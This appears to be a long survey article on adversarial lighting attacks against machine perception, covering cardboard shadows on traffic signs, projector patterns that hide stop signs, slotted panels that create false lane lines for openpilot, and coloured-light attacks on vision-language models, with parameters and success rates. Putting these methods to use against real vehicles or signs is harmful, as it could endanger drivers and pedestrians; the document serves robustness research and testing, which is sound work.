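# Adversarial lighting: attacks on machine perception with shadows, coloured and shaped light, and weather

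## How light forms an image and how a lighting attack works

Adversarial lighting is the deliberate use of light to make a computer vision system misread a scene that a person would still read correctly. The light can come from a lamp, a projector or a laser pointer, or it can be sunlight blocked with a card or reflected off a mirror. Some attacks exist only in software, where a program redraws a photograph as if the lamps had moved. The attacker touches neither the object nor the model. The targets are perception models, which are trained to turn camera images into labels, object positions, distances, descriptions or actions. Researchers published the known attacks mostly to test which lighting makes these models fail.

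Research on adversarial lighting is part of the study of adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone chooses to make a model fail although a person would still judge them correctly. Only a minority of that work uses light. The survey *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2022, last revised January 2026) sorts 39 papers by the form of the attack: 21 used patches, such as stickers or printed clothing, 10 used light or other optical means, and 8 used 3D-printed objects.

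### From light to pixel values

A camera records the light that surfaces send back to it. Two quantities fix how much that is: the light that falls on the surface, and the surface's reflectance, the share of incoming light of each colour that it sends back. Where several sources light the same spot, their contributions add up:

light leaving the surface = reflectance × (light from source 1 + light from source 2 + …)

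The multiplication happens separately for each colour. Attack papers use fuller versions of the same equation. *VIPA* (Han, Deng and Huang, 2026) models a projector shining on an object while a camera views it from many sides. Its reflectance depends on the directions of light and view, which allows for gloss. A separate term represents the ambient light already in the scene, which the attacker does not control. *Optical Adversarial Attack* (Gnanasambandam, Sherman and Chan, 2021) writes each captured pixel as g = Vz + b, where z is the red, green and blue light from the projector, b is the background light, and V is a three-by-three matrix for that spot on the surface. V needs nine entries because some of the projector's green light, for example, also registers in the camera's red and blue channels. Six photographs of the scene under known projected patterns are enough to estimate the model.

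A camera's raw sensor values rise linearly with the light received, as the thesis *Image color correction, enhancement, and editing* (2021) explains, and exposure scales them all together. Light beyond the sensor's capacity saturates a pixel, so the camera records only the maximum value, an effect called clipping. *Mobile Computational Photography* (2021) describes the steps that follow. For white balance, the camera estimates how the light would register in red, green and blue, then divides each channel of every pixel by the estimate for that channel, so that a white sheet looks white under a yellowish bulb. Later, a tone curve and gamma encoding compress the brightness scale and give dark tones a larger part of it.

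Suppose a traffic sign's red face reflects 0.60 of the incoming red light and 0.05 of the green and the blue. Under white light of strength 1 in each channel, the camera receives (0.60, 0.05, 0.05). Doubling the green light gives (0.60, 0.10, 0.05), and the sign is still plainly red because its face reflects so little green. Under the same light, a white sheet that reflects 0.90 of every channel would return (0.90, 1.80, 0.90), but the camera's scale ends at 1, so the green value is clipped and the camera records (0.90, 1.00, 0.90). Halving the original white light instead gives (0.30, 0.025, 0.025) for the sign. The ratio of red to green is still 12 to 1, so the hue stays the same and only the brightness drops.

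White balance undoes part of this. If the extra green light covers the whole scene and the camera estimates it correctly, dividing the green channel by two returns the sign to (0.60, 0.05, 0.05). Unless the camera treats clipped highlights separately, the white sheet turns magenta because its clipped green value falls to 0.50. If the green light falls only on the sign, correcting the sign by dividing the whole channel will tint everything around it.

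Gamma encoding also helps the attacker. A small amount of light added to a dark channel changes the stored number more than it would without the encoding. With an exponent of 1/2.2, a common approximation, the sign's green value of 0.05 becomes 65 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, and 0.10 becomes 90.

### Simple lighting changes and complex illumination

A simple lighting change alters brightness, contrast or gamma uniformly across the image. *AdaptiveISP* (2024), a study of camera processing for object detection, gives formulas for two of these. Exposure multiplies each pixel value I by 2^p, with p between −3.5 and 3.5, so the result ranges from about one eleventh of the original brightness to eleven times it. Gamma raises I to the power p, with p between 1/3 and 3. Every pixel follows the same rule, so a pixel that was brighter than its neighbour stays brighter unless both clip, and edges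 stay in the same place.

Complex illumination varies across the scene in shape, direction, colour or number of sources, and includes shadows and the effects of weather. It can create an edge in the image where the object has none. It can also reverse which of two surfaces appears brighter. For example, a grey patch with reflectance 0.40 in full light returns 0.40, while a white patch with reflectance 0.90 under a third of that light returns only 0.30. Changing a photograph's exposure or gamma cannot reverse the order in this way, so a model's accuracy across every value of p in the formulas above is not evidence of how it handles a hard-edged shadow.

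Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *When Lighting Deceives*, made a related complaint about earlier attacks. Many of these used a mask that marks each pixel as lit or unlit, or changed the light in ways too plain to stand for real conditions. Liu and colleagues describe the lighting of an image as a sum of N pools of light, each with a centre, an intensity I and a radius r, and each fading outwards along a bell curve:

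F(z) = Σ Iᵢ · exp(−‖z − (xᵢ, yᵢ)‖² / 2rᵢ²)

F(z) is the total light at point z. A second program then relights the image by re-rendering it as it would look under those lights. The pools of light have positions in the flat picture but no depth, so the formula is a convenient way to control the light, while the relighting program handles the physics.

### How much a lamp can change

Light from different sources adds up, so the effect of an attacker's lamp depends on how much light is already there. If an object in a dim room receives 200 lux (the unit for light falling on a surface), a lamp that adds 200 lux doubles the light. Outdoors by day, the same object may receive 20,000 lux, and the same lamp adds only 1%. Doubling the light there would take a lamp 100 times as strong. The camera's exposure setting doesn't change these ratios, because it scales lamp light and daylight alike. On the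 red sign, the 1% increase would raise the red value from 0.60 to 0.606, about one step in 255 after gamma encoding.

The calculation assumes a lamp of roughly the same colour as daylight, spread evenly over the object. A coloured lamp concentrates its effect in one or two channels, and a laser puts its power into a small spot, so both have a larger effect than the 1% suggests. Strong ambient light still limits attacks in experiments, and Wei and colleagues list it among the reasons why attacks that project patterns onto faces fail. Reports of an attack's success rate, the share of cases in which it makes the model fail, should therefore include two lux readings, one for the added light and one for the surroundings. By contrast, a card between the sun and a sign blocks a fixed share of the light, so the shadow attack published in 2022 does not weaken as the day gets brighter.

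The success of a projected-light attack depends on the surface as well as the projector. A projector can send out only values between 0 and 1 in each channel, and Gnanasambandam and colleagues worked out which captured colours those values can produce at each pixel. A narrow range of colours limits how far the attacker can move the image towards another class, and a better search algorithm cannot widen it. Fabric and rough surfaces respond well to projected light, but a bright red shirt is difficult because its red value is already too strong, and an apple is difficult because it is shiny. The camera's settings can also ruin an attack. Gnanasambandam and colleagues computed a pattern for a metal stop sign at a sensor gain of ISO 800, and it still worked from ISO 200 to 1600 but failed at 3200, where many pixels saturated.

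### Digital and physical tests, and access to the model

In its original form, an adversarial example is an image x + δ, where x is a picture that the model classifies correctly and δ is a change, smaller than some bound ε, that makes the model misclassify it. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) adapts this definition to real scenes by writing x + R(M(δ), c), where M is making the pattern, for instance by printing or projecting it, R is capturing it with a camera, and c is the conditions, such as weather, distance and viewing angle. Both steps lose some of the pattern, so a change that was only just large enough in the stored image may no longer fool the model. Physical attacks therefore tend to use changes that people can see but would not find suspicious.

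A digital test edits stored images, while a physical test changes a real scene and photographs it. Digital tests need few resources and let a tester apply thousands of different lights to the same picture, but their accuracy depends on how well the software simulates light. *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2025) describes earlier work by Daimo and colleagues on models that estimate distance from a single image. They designed projection patterns in a computer graphics simulation, but the patterns did worse when physically projected because reflectance, ambient light and camera noise are hard to simulate.

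Tests also differ in how much access the attacker has to the model. In a white-box test, the attacker has the model's internals and can compute gradients, which give the direction of the small input change that most increases the error. In a black-box test, the attacker has only the model's outputs. Wei and colleagues add a gray-box setting, in which the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the trained weights.

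In lighting attacks, the use of a black-box search does not prove that the attacker lacked inside knowledge of the model. A gradient-based attack needs gradients through the simulated light as well as through the model. Han, Deng and Huang trained a simulator of projector, scene and camera that allows this. Liu and colleagues used a relighting program that does not supply gradients, so they relied on a black-box search even though their target, the image-and-text model CLIP, is openly available. Black-box attacks also differ in what output they require. Many need the model's probability for every label, which a system that returns only its final answer would not provide.

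### The search for a harmful light

Most lighting attacks run the same loop:

1. Describe the light by a few parameters, such as position, size, colour and intensity.
2. Render that light onto a stored image or a simulated scene, or project it onto a real one.
3. Query the model and turn its output into a score.
4. Update the parameters, and repeat until the model fails or the budget runs out.

*Shedding Light on VLN Robustness* (2025) tests an agent that follows instructions to navigate rendered rooms. The attack loop adjusts a single parameter, the room's brightness. In each round, it tries the room slightly brighter and slightly darker than before, compares how badly the agent does, and moves towards the more disruptive setting.

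In *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) attack vision-language models (VLMs), which relate images to text, by searching over nine numbers that define a coloured triangle of light. Two numbers place the centre of a circle, one sets its radius, three angles place the triangle's corners on the circle, and three numbers set the colour. The program lays the triangle over the photograph at half transparency and gets the model's probabilities for 80 object names. It tries to minimise log p − H, where p is the probability of the correct name (plus a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm finite) and H is the entropy of the answer, which is high when the probability is spread over many names. The search stops when the correct name no longer ranks first, or after 200 rounds of 50 candidates, so it uses at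 most 10,000 queries per image.

The attack has only nine parameters, while one that edits pixels can change each of the more than 150,000 colour values in a 224 by 224 pixel photograph. With so few parameters, it becomes practical to search without gradients and possible to build the result. Zhao and colleagues cut out their triangles using a protractor and shone a flashlight through coloured plastic sheets. The sheets come in a limited range of colours, so for the physical test the team first photographed them with the target camera and started the search from the measured colours.

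An attacker can update the light in several ways. Random search tries lights at random and keeps the most harmful one. Zhao and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate lights, selects the more harmful ones as parents, swaps parts of their parameter lists and changes some values at random. An evolution strategy draws a batch of lights from a probability distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the most harmful ones. Liu and colleagues used a version called CMA-ES, which also learns which parameters should change together.

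Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to all the queries so far and uses it to pick the next light to try. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Bayesian Optimization* (2019) applied the method to ordinary pixel changes. It suits attacks where each query takes a lot of time or effort, as in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026), where each query is a run of a robot under a spotlight. That attack's six parameters are the spotlight's hue, saturation, value, intensity, height and beam angle.

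No method on this list is guaranteed to find the worst possible light. A search that fails after 200 queries may succeed with more, so a test result is hard to interpret without the query budget.

A light that works from one camera position may also stop working when the camera moves. The usual remedy is expectation over transformation, which scores each candidate light by its average effect over many viewpoints, distances or other conditions instead of by a single picture. Han, Deng and Huang photographed their scenes from 18 viewpoints to train the simulator, combined the losses from several views at every update, then checked the finished projection from 20 randomly chosen positions. Averaging over conditions takes more work per candidate. For example, a physical search without a simulator must photograph every light it tries ten times to cover ten viewpoints.

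### "Projecting Trouble" and the first physical constraints

*Projecting Trouble* (Nichols and Jasper, 2018) describes an early attempt to run such a loop with real light, and its result is easy to misread. Nichols and Jasper aimed an office projector and a webcam at a printed picture of a horse. The projector showed a grid of 32 by 32 squares, all black except one. A search using differential evolution, a method similar to genetic algorithms, chose that square's position and colour. For each candidate, the projector lit the picture, the webcam captured it, and a small classifier for ten kinds of object scored the image. The probability of "horse" fell from 98% to 22%. With a toy car in place of the picture, "automobile" fell from 89% to 43% and "truck" rose to 57%.

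These two trials lacked a comparison with light that nobody had optimised. Nichols and Jasper supplied it in a second round, with one toy for each of the ten classes and four conditions: ambient light only, plain white light from the projector, white light with a randomly placed and coloured square, and white light with a square that the search had chosen. The condition with the random square is a random-light control, the same kind of light with parameters drawn by chance, which separates the effect of the light from the effect of the search. Four toys (automobile, bird, horse and ship) kept a probability of practically 1.00 throughout. The mean probability of the correct class for the other six was:

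| Toy | Ambient light | White light | Random square | Searched square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Cat | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Deer | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Dog | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Frog | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Truck | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

White light alone caused nearly all the damage. The search had a visible advantage only for the dog and perhaps the deer, and it did worse than plain white for the frog. The comparison puts the search at a slight disadvantage because its column averages all 200 lights it tried, including weak ones. Its best light brought the dog down to 0.12, but the random squares reached 0.14 in only 20 tries.

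The toy results also support the point about surfaces. The printed horse was easy to disrupt, but the attack had no effect on the toy horse, so an object's class is a poor guide to whether an attack will work. With only one toy per class, the experiment cannot show whether shape, paint or size in the picture made the difference. Even without added light, the classifier's output varied a good deal with a toy's distance and orientation. Nichols and Jasper moved each toy to where it scored highest before recording.

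An attack with light faces constraints that an attack on pixels does not. A projector can only add light, so it can brighten a spot but cannot darken it below the ambient level, and no amount of projected light will turn a dark colour white. The angle of projection and the texture of the scene affect the reflected colours. The camera then rebalances colour in response to the added light, so the colour in the final image can differ from the one selected by the attacker's search. Sensor noise also varies from one photograph to the next, even on a fully manual camera.

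## Testing a model with shadows

In sunlight, a piece of cardboard can cast a shadow dark enough to change how a traffic sign looks in a camera image. *Shadows can be Dangerous* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2022) used this effect to test traffic sign classifiers, and later shadow attacks build on its method.

### How the method places and darkens a shadow

The method starts from a photograph of a sign. A mask marks the sign's pixels, and a triangle marks where the shadow falls. The program darkens only the pixels inside both.

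To darken a pixel, the program converts it to CIELAB, a colour space that separates lightness (L*) from two colour values, a* for green to red and b* for blue to yellow. It multiplies L* by a coefficient k, leaves a* and b* unchanged, and converts the pixel back. A lower k gives a darker shadow. In 400 photographs from a public collection of shadow images, Zhong and colleagues found that lightness in shadow averaged 0.43 times the lightness outside it.

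The red sign face from the previous section reflects (0.60, 0.05, 0.05) of the red, green and blue light. In CIELAB, it has an L* of 48, an a* of 55 and a b* of 32. With k at 0.43, L* drops to 21. Converting back gives (0.19, −0.01, 0.00), which becomes (0.19, 0, 0) because a pixel cannot hold a negative value. The edit cuts the pixel's luminance to roughly 19%, but a neutral shadow that let through 19% of the light would give (0.11, 0.01, 0.01), so the simulated shadow is a purer and brighter red than the real one. The edit also darkens white more than red. The L* of a white area drops from 100 to 43, which leaves 13% of the light, whereas a real shadow would take the same share from both colours.

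The search must find six numbers, the coordinates of the triangle's corners. Zhong and colleagues first tried to estimate gradients from queries, but this failed, probably because a pixel is either inside the triangle or outside it, so moving a corner slightly often changes nothing. They switched to particle swarm optimisation, in which each candidate triangle moves towards the best position it has found so far and the best that any candidate has found. The score is the model's probability for the correct label. The search stops as soon as the label changes, and can restart up to four times if it fails.

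For physical tests, the team first casts an arbitrary shadow on the real sign to measure k. They then average the score over the original photograph and ten copies with random changes in perspective, resolution, brightness, motion blur and k. Varying k allows for errors in its measurement. Once the search finds a shadow that produces a wrong label, a second search raises the probability of that label, so that the mistake persists from one video frame to the next.

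### Results on two sign datasets

The team attacked two classifiers, one trained on the 16 most common classes of US signs in LISA and the other on the 43 classes of German signs in GTSRB. At k = 0.43, the attack succeeded on 98.23% of the LISA test images and 90.47% of the GTSRB ones. The table shows how the success rate and the average number of queries depend on k. Its second column, calculated with the CIELAB formula, gives the share of light that each k leaves on a white surface.

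| k | Light left on white | LISA success | LISA queries | GTSRB success | GTSRB queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 3% | 100.00% | 27 | 97.37% | 98 |
| 0.30 | 6% | 99.73% | 38 | 95.14% | 113 |
| 0.43 | 13% | 98.23% | 91 | 90.47% | 127 |
| 0.50 | 18% | 96.04% | 137 | 87.15% | 156 |
| 0.60 | 28% | 88.81% | 196 | 80.36% | 232 |
| 0.70 | 41% | 72.71% | 293 | 66.73% | 343 |

Even a shadow that leaves 41% of the light fools both classifiers on about seven images in ten. The rates are shares of all test images, including those the classifier misreads without a shadow, but these make up only 0.37% of LISA and 1.00% of GTSRB. More importantly, the team removed images in which the sign was already dark, so the rates apply to well-lit signs.

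Zhong and colleagues did not report a control with randomly placed triangular shadows. The low query counts suggest that one would have been informative. The search succeeded after 27 queries on average, so many of the successful triangles had probably barely been optimised. The classifiers may just perform poorly on signs in deep shadow. That would be worse for anyone using them, because ordinary shadows from trees and buildings could also cause errors.

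A tester who reports the share of signs still classified correctly under attack should also state which shadow shapes the search allowed. Increasing the number of corners from three to nine raised the attack's success rate on GTSRB from 90.80% to 97.59%. With triangles, increasing the number of search starts from 10 to 100 raised it only from 91.76% to 93.22%. Zhong and colleagues used triangles because shapes with many corners look unnatural and are harder to cut out.

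Retraining on random shadows made both classifiers harder to fool. The attack has had much less effect on general-purpose models. Zhao and colleagues found that it reduced six VLMs' accuracy in answering questions about images by between 0 and 13 percentage points.

### The physical tests and the limits of the attack

For the outdoor test, the team used cardboard to cast the computed shadow on a US speed limit 25 sign and filmed 220 frames while moving a camera towards it. The classifier misread every frame and classified 95.91% of them as "speed limit 35". A system that takes a majority vote over many frames would therefore have made the same mistake. The team drew the box around the sign by hand in each frame, so the test does not cover how a vehicle finds the sign.

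They repeated the test with a flashlight in a dark stairwell, using four speed limit signs and 100 frames for each. The model misread three signs in every frame and the fourth in 95%. The most common wrong label accounted for 71% to 93% of the frames, so the mistakes were less consistent than outdoors. They don't report an error rate for the same approach without the shadow in either test, and the outdoor result comes from a single sign.

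Zhong and colleagues state that the attack needs one strong light source, and the table helps to explain why. If two equally bright lamps light a sign from different sides, a card that blocks one of them leaves half of the light. That gives a k of about 0.76, a weaker shadow than any in the table. Under an overcast sky, light arrives from all directions and a small card blocks very little of it. A shadow test on a cloudy day is therefore much weaker than one with the same card in sunshine.

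The attack also cannot target a chosen wrong label. Zhong and colleagues suspect this is because a shadow changes the image in so few ways. The second search only reinforces whichever mistake the first one found. The method can therefore estimate how often a shadow makes a model misread a 25 sign, but it is a poor way to find out whether some shadow could make the model read it as 80.

### What the lightness model leaves out

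A simulated shadow differs from a real one in several ways. Some differences favour the attacker and make the test too hard, meaning that the model fails more often than it would under real shadows. Others make the test too easy.

The triangle has a sharp edge. Seen from the ground, the sun is about half a degree wide, so the edge of a real shadow blurs over roughly 9 mm for every metre between the object and the sign. If a 60 cm sign is 64 pixels wide in the photograph, a card one metre away produces a blur of about one pixel, and a sharp edge is a fair approximation. A branch ten metres away produces a blur of about ten pixels. If the classifier reacts to the edge as well as to the darkness, a test with sharp edges is harder than one with the real shadows of trees and buildings.

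Leaving out the colour of outdoor shade probably makes the test too easy. When the card blocks the sun, blue sky still lights the shaded area. Zhong and colleagues found that a* in shadow was 0.99 times its value outside the shadow, and b* 0.90 times, and took this as support for leaving both unchanged. However, those ratios depend on how the software stores the numbers. The team discarded signs with an average lightness below 120, although L* ends at 100, so they must have used a scale of 0 to 255. On that scale, software normally adds 128 to a* and b*. A neutral grey then has a stored b* of 128, and a tenth less is 115, or a true b* of −13, which is visibly blue. A classifier that relies on colour would face this additional change outdoors. The omission also puts an attacker at a disadvantage, because the search has optimised the triangle for the wrong colours.

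The third omission is the movement of the sun. The shadow of a card one metre from a sign moves by at least 4 mm a minute. Zhong and colleagues simulated this for eight German speed limit signs, with a card fixed so that its shadow would cause an error at 8:30 in the morning. The errors lasted from dozens of seconds to several minutes. In one case, the classifier labelled a 30 sign as 80 from 8:28:07 to 8:30:06, then as 20 until 8:30:52, and correctly before and after. A success rate from still images therefore overstates the danger of a fixed card at any given moment. Still images understate the danger of natural shadows, because a sign may pass through thousands of shadow positions in a day and a handful of test images will miss most of them.

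### Shadows that persist as a car approaches

Later shadow tests on signs have mostly been digital. For *Traffic Sign Recognition Under Visual Perturbations* (2025), Khan, Choi and colleagues edited shadows, light patches and simulated obstructions into sign images. *Time Traveling to Defend Against Adversarial Example Attacks in Image Classification* (2024) applies Zhong's attack to Street View photographs and notes that the tester needs a new mask for every image because the sign's outline changes with the viewing angle.

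A driving system captures many images of a sign as it approaches, and a shadow that fools the classifier in one frame may fail in the next. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025), in *Attention-Aware Temporal Adversarial Shadows on Traffic Sign Sequences*, therefore searched for a single shadow to use throughout each approach. They used the GTSRB sequences, which each show one sign in 30 frames, and counted an attack as successful only if the classifier misclassified at least a set number of the frames. Their genetic algorithm chose the corners of a triangle or quadrilateral and a darkness equivalent to a k between 0.3 and 0.9, and the program also blurred the shadow's edges.

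With triangles, the attack caused errors in at least 17 of the 30 frames in 84.2% of the test sequences. That share fell to 64.2% for at least 27 frames and 52.3% for at least 29. Quadrilaterals were slightly more effective, at 87.5%, 68.3% and 56.9%. The same attack can appear to succeed in about half of the sequences or in more than 80% of them, depending on the threshold the tester picks.

The design calls for caution because the simulated shadow grows across the sign's face as the camera approaches. The program crops every frame to the sign and resizes it to 128 by 128 pixels, then enlarges the shadow from frame to frame, for example from 0.6 to 1.0 of its full size. A shadow that stays in place on a sign would keep the same size relative to the sign at any camera distance.

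MohajerAnsari and colleagues report that success rises by 11 to 18 percentage points when the search also tries to shift the areas that a second model, a vision transformer, treats as important. But their algorithm, as printed, keeps the candidates with the lowest value of one minus the probability of the correct label, which would favour shadows that leave the model's answer correct. If the code does the same, the gain was measured against a search that favoured the wrong shadows.

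### Lane detection and bright stripes in a shadow

In the most extensive shadow test outside sign recognition, the harm comes from the lit gaps in a shadow rather than the shadow itself. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024, revised 2026) describes a roadside panel with two slots. The panel shades the road, while sunlight passes through the slots and forms two bright stripes that resemble painted lines.

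A genetic algorithm searched for bright stripes that lane detectors would mistake for lane lines, varying each stripe's length, width, angle and distance from the real line. It simulated each stripe by brightening a strip of a road image, then scored it by how much of the strip three detectors marked as a line and how many of them made the mistake. All three consistently mistook a stripe for a lane line when it was about as wide as a real marking, longer than 10 m and within 15 degrees of the lane's direction.

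Out of 2,000 stripe configurations, 403 fooled the detector TwinLiteNet, 263 fooled CLRerNet and 211 fooled HybridNets. When the researchers reduced the contrast inside the successful stripes, between 84.4% and 99.3% of the false lines disappeared, depending on the detector. As a control, they made the same adjustment to another patch of road, which removed only 1.5% to 18.1%. This shows that the effect depends on the contrast inside the stripes. The researchers attribute it to software that removes shadows from images before lane detection but leaves the bright patches, though they acknowledge that the control does not isolate this step. The results also fit a simpler explanation, which is that the detectors mistake the stripes for lane lines because both are bright against a darker road.

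The team connected openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, to a driving simulator to test whether false lines change how a car drives. One stripe was not enough because the system used the real markings or the curb instead. Two parallel stripes formed a complete false lane, and the car followed it. Across three scenarios and speeds from 10 to 60 mph, 35 m stripes succeeded in 93.33% of cases on average.

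On a miniature road 1.65 m long, brighter stripes misled an openpilot device sooner. The device travelled 63.5 cm before it first misidentified a stripe as a lane boundary at 40 lux, but only about 10 cm at 757 lux. The team does not give the ambient light level in lux for these tests, so the result is difficult to apply to another site. In a full-size test on closed ground, a car running openpilot left its lane and hit cardboard barriers. However, the test lane was only 1.6 m wide, compared with the 3.6 m the team gives for a typical US street.

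The sun limits this attack more than the simulations suggest. The team used five years of solar data from five US locations to calculate how often sunlight would be strong enough and at a suitable angle. The median across road directions was 2% to 4% of daylight intervals for a panel 5 m up and 9% to 17% for one 10 m up. These figures already assume a suitable place for the panel beside the road.

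The claim that drivers would not notice the stripes also needs to be judged against the control trials. The team showed driving videos to 60 people, who pressed a key when something seemed abnormal. In clear weather, they missed the stripes in 80% of trials, but they also raised an alarm in 14% of the trials without an attack. Some of the alarms in the other 20% may therefore have been reactions to something else. The participants were also watching slow recordings of empty roads, which is quite different from supervising a real car.

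### Depth estimation, object detection and face recognition

Nobody appears to have published an attack that uses cast shadows against models that estimate depth from camera images. In the nearest work, one team projected patterns onto the scene, and *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) deals with damage to the camera's lens. Shadows are worth testing because a shadow edge on a flat road could plausibly look like a step or an object, but nobody has published a measurement of how often that happens.

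Camera-based object detection has no established shadow attack either. *Invisible but Detected* (Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack called "Shadow Hack", but it targets lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. A lidar shadow is a gap in the measured points, normally behind an object that blocks the laser. The team created such gaps by laying mirror sheets on the ground, and detectors reported a car where there was none. In physical tests at 10 m, this worked 100% of the time against one detector and 98% against another.

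The training data was part of the cause. In KITTI, the driving dataset used to train these detectors, 332 of 28,242 labelled cars contain no lidar points, so a model can learn to detect a car in an empty space. These findings don't show how a camera-based detector would respond to a dark patch on the road.

The survey *Single-Image Shadow Removal Using Deep Learning* (2024) mentions a "shadow-adaptive attack" on networks that remove shadows from photographs. This name is also misleading, because the attack casts no shadow. It adds noise to the image, adjusted to the brightness of each pixel.

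For face recognition, the closest match is *Adversarial Relighting Against Face Recognition* (2021), which searches for directions and strengths of light that mislead the system and redraws the face under that light. Moving the light can change the shading of the nose and eye sockets, but the method does not add shadows cast by other objects. Testers therefore have no published attack to start from when testing face recognition with the shadow of a hat brim or a window frame.

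## Testing with coloured and shaped light cast on objects

Testers can vary the colour of light cast on an object as well as its shape and brightness, whereas a shadow varies only in shape and darkness. A projector offers the most control because it can cast a different colour on each point of the object. Lasers, mirrors and flashlights offer much less control, but they are cheap and easier to use outside a laboratory.

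### A projector with a measured scene

OPAD, the attack by Gnanasambandam and colleagues, computes its pattern from the equation given earlier, g = Vz + b, where z is the light from the projector. The computer controls z by sending the projector a number f, which the projector converts to light according to its response curve M, so the full equation is g = V·M(f) + b.

The six photographs mentioned earlier provide the values of the unknowns. The first shows the scene under uniform grey light with an intensity of 85 out of 255. In the next three, the red, green and blue are raised to 140 in turn, which shows how much each colour spills into the other channels. The fifth shows uniform grey at 140. In the last, the projected pattern runs through every intensity from 0 to 255, which traces the curve M.

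OPAD projects uniform grey light onto the object, then adds a pattern that can either brighten or dim the grey. For a metal stop sign, Gnanasambandam and colleagues set the grey to 140. The attack should therefore be compared with the object under plain grey light, not with the projector off. They report that most classifiers tolerate the grey light, but in Nichols and Jasper's experiment, plain white light did nearly all the damage, so a tester has to measure this baseline for each model.

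Each iteration of the search takes an ordinary gradient step on the stored image and works out which projector values would produce the result. It clips those values to what the projector can display, then calculates the image they would produce. The team ran 20 iterations per attack without taking further photographs.

Each attack was designed to force a specific wrong label from one of two classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into classes. The 64 attacks covered every combination of four objects, four target labels, two classifiers and two limits on the size of the change, and 31 succeeded. The choice of classifier made little difference (17 successes against 14). All 16 attacks on a cardigan worked, compared with 8 on a basketball, 4 on a mug and 3 on a teddy bear, so a test on only one of these objects could have given a success rate anywhere from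 19% to 100%.

A random-light control matters less here than in most lighting tests because the attacks were targeted. Random light might well stop a classifier from recognising a cardigan, but it would rarely make the classifier label it a whiskey jug.

Measuring each spot on the surface also made the attack more successful. The team tried to get a book classified as each of 15 other classes and succeeded with 10, while an earlier projector method, which applies a single colour correction to the whole scene, succeeded with 3. The pattern on the stop sign kept working when the camera moved 30 degrees to the side, but failed when the camera zoomed out too far. Gnanasambandam and colleagues say the pattern cannot go unnoticed, because it has to be strong enough to still work after the projector and the surface alter it.

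### SLAP and the effect of daylight

Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2020), in *SLAP*, used a projector to hide a stop sign. They used examples instead of an equation to model how the sign, projector and camera behave. The projector showed 27 colours, made by combining three levels each of red, green and blue, while a webcam recorded the sign. For each colour, the team took the median of ten frames to remove sensor noise. They also left ten frames without projection between colours, because the camera needed several frames to settle.

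They then trained a small neural network to predict the recorded colour from the surface colour and the projected one. Its average error was below 1% per channel. Its predictions for a real sign cover a narrow range of colours. Almost anything projected onto the red face comes out as a shade of red, while the white parts can take on bluish tones.

The team used a gradient search to choose colours for a grid of 25 by 25 cells, scoring each version on synthetic road scenes that varied the sign's size, angle, rotation and brightness. They filmed the test at distances of 1 to 12 m and up to 30 degrees to either side. They used a phone instead of the calibration webcam, so the results do not depend on that webcam.

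The projector stood 2 m from the sign and added about 800 lux of white light at full brightness. Lovisotto and colleagues varied the ambient light in a lecture hall and computed new patterns for each level. The table gives the share of video frames in which each model missed the stop sign, and its second column gives the 800 lux divided by the ambient light. YOLOv3 and Mask R-CNN are object detectors, which locate objects in a whole picture, while Gtsrb-CNN and Lisa-CNN classify a sign already cropped from the picture.

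| Ambient light | Projected ÷ ambient | YOLOv3 | Mask R-CNN | Gtsrb-CNN | Lisa-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 lux | 6.7 | 100.0% | 97.1% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| 300 lux | 2.7 | 96.5% | 14.0% | 48.0% | 100.0% |
| 600 lux | 1.3 | 17.8% | 0.4% | 7.2% | 57.5% |

The exact values should be treated with caution, because the same paper gives 69% for Lisa-CNN at 600 lux, not 57.5%, in a separate comparison of defences. The decline is clear either way, and it begins at light levels that are dim by outdoor standards. On a sunny day, which the team puts at about 18,000 lux, keeping the ratio of 6.7 would take 120,000 lux of projected light. That is 150 times what their projector delivered and more than direct sunlight. They conclude that the attack is feasible below about 400 lux, on dark overcast days or close to sunrise and sunset.

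They ran their road test shortly before sunset, with 120 lux on the sign. They drove towards it at 10 to 15 km/h with the headlights on, filming from 18 m down to about 7 m, and reused the patterns computed indoors. Both sign classifiers failed throughout, and the two detectors missed the sign in more than 77% of frames. The projector again stood only 2 m from the sign. The team calculated that a $3,200 model could deliver the same light from 7.5 m and a $44,379 model from 13 m.

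Lovisotto and colleagues compared the attack with an unlit sign, so that comparison does not show how much of the effect comes from brightness alone. They also tested patterns on models other than the intended one, and these results show that the design of the pattern mattered for Gtsrb-CNN. At 120 lux, with the same projector, this classifier missed the sign in 99.9% of frames under the pattern computed for it, but in none under the pattern computed for YOLOv3.

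By contrast, Google's commercial vision service may not have needed an adversarial pattern to fail. At 120 lux, it missed the sign in 72% to 100% of the tested frames with each of the four patterns. The team also had to leave out frames from beyond 6 m, where the service missed most signs even without an attack. A trial with plain white light would have shown whether the pattern was necessary.

### Patterns tested on the real object

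OPAD and SLAP both depend on a model of the scene. *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation*, published in December 2025, does not use one. "Physics-in-the-loop" means that the researchers projected every candidate pattern onto the real object, photographed the object and passed the photograph to a model that estimates depth.

The goal was to make furniture vanish from the depth map. The target was therefore the depth of the same room without the object, and the score added up the differences between estimated and target depth over the object's surface:

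f(δ) = Σ |estimated depth under pattern δ − target depth|

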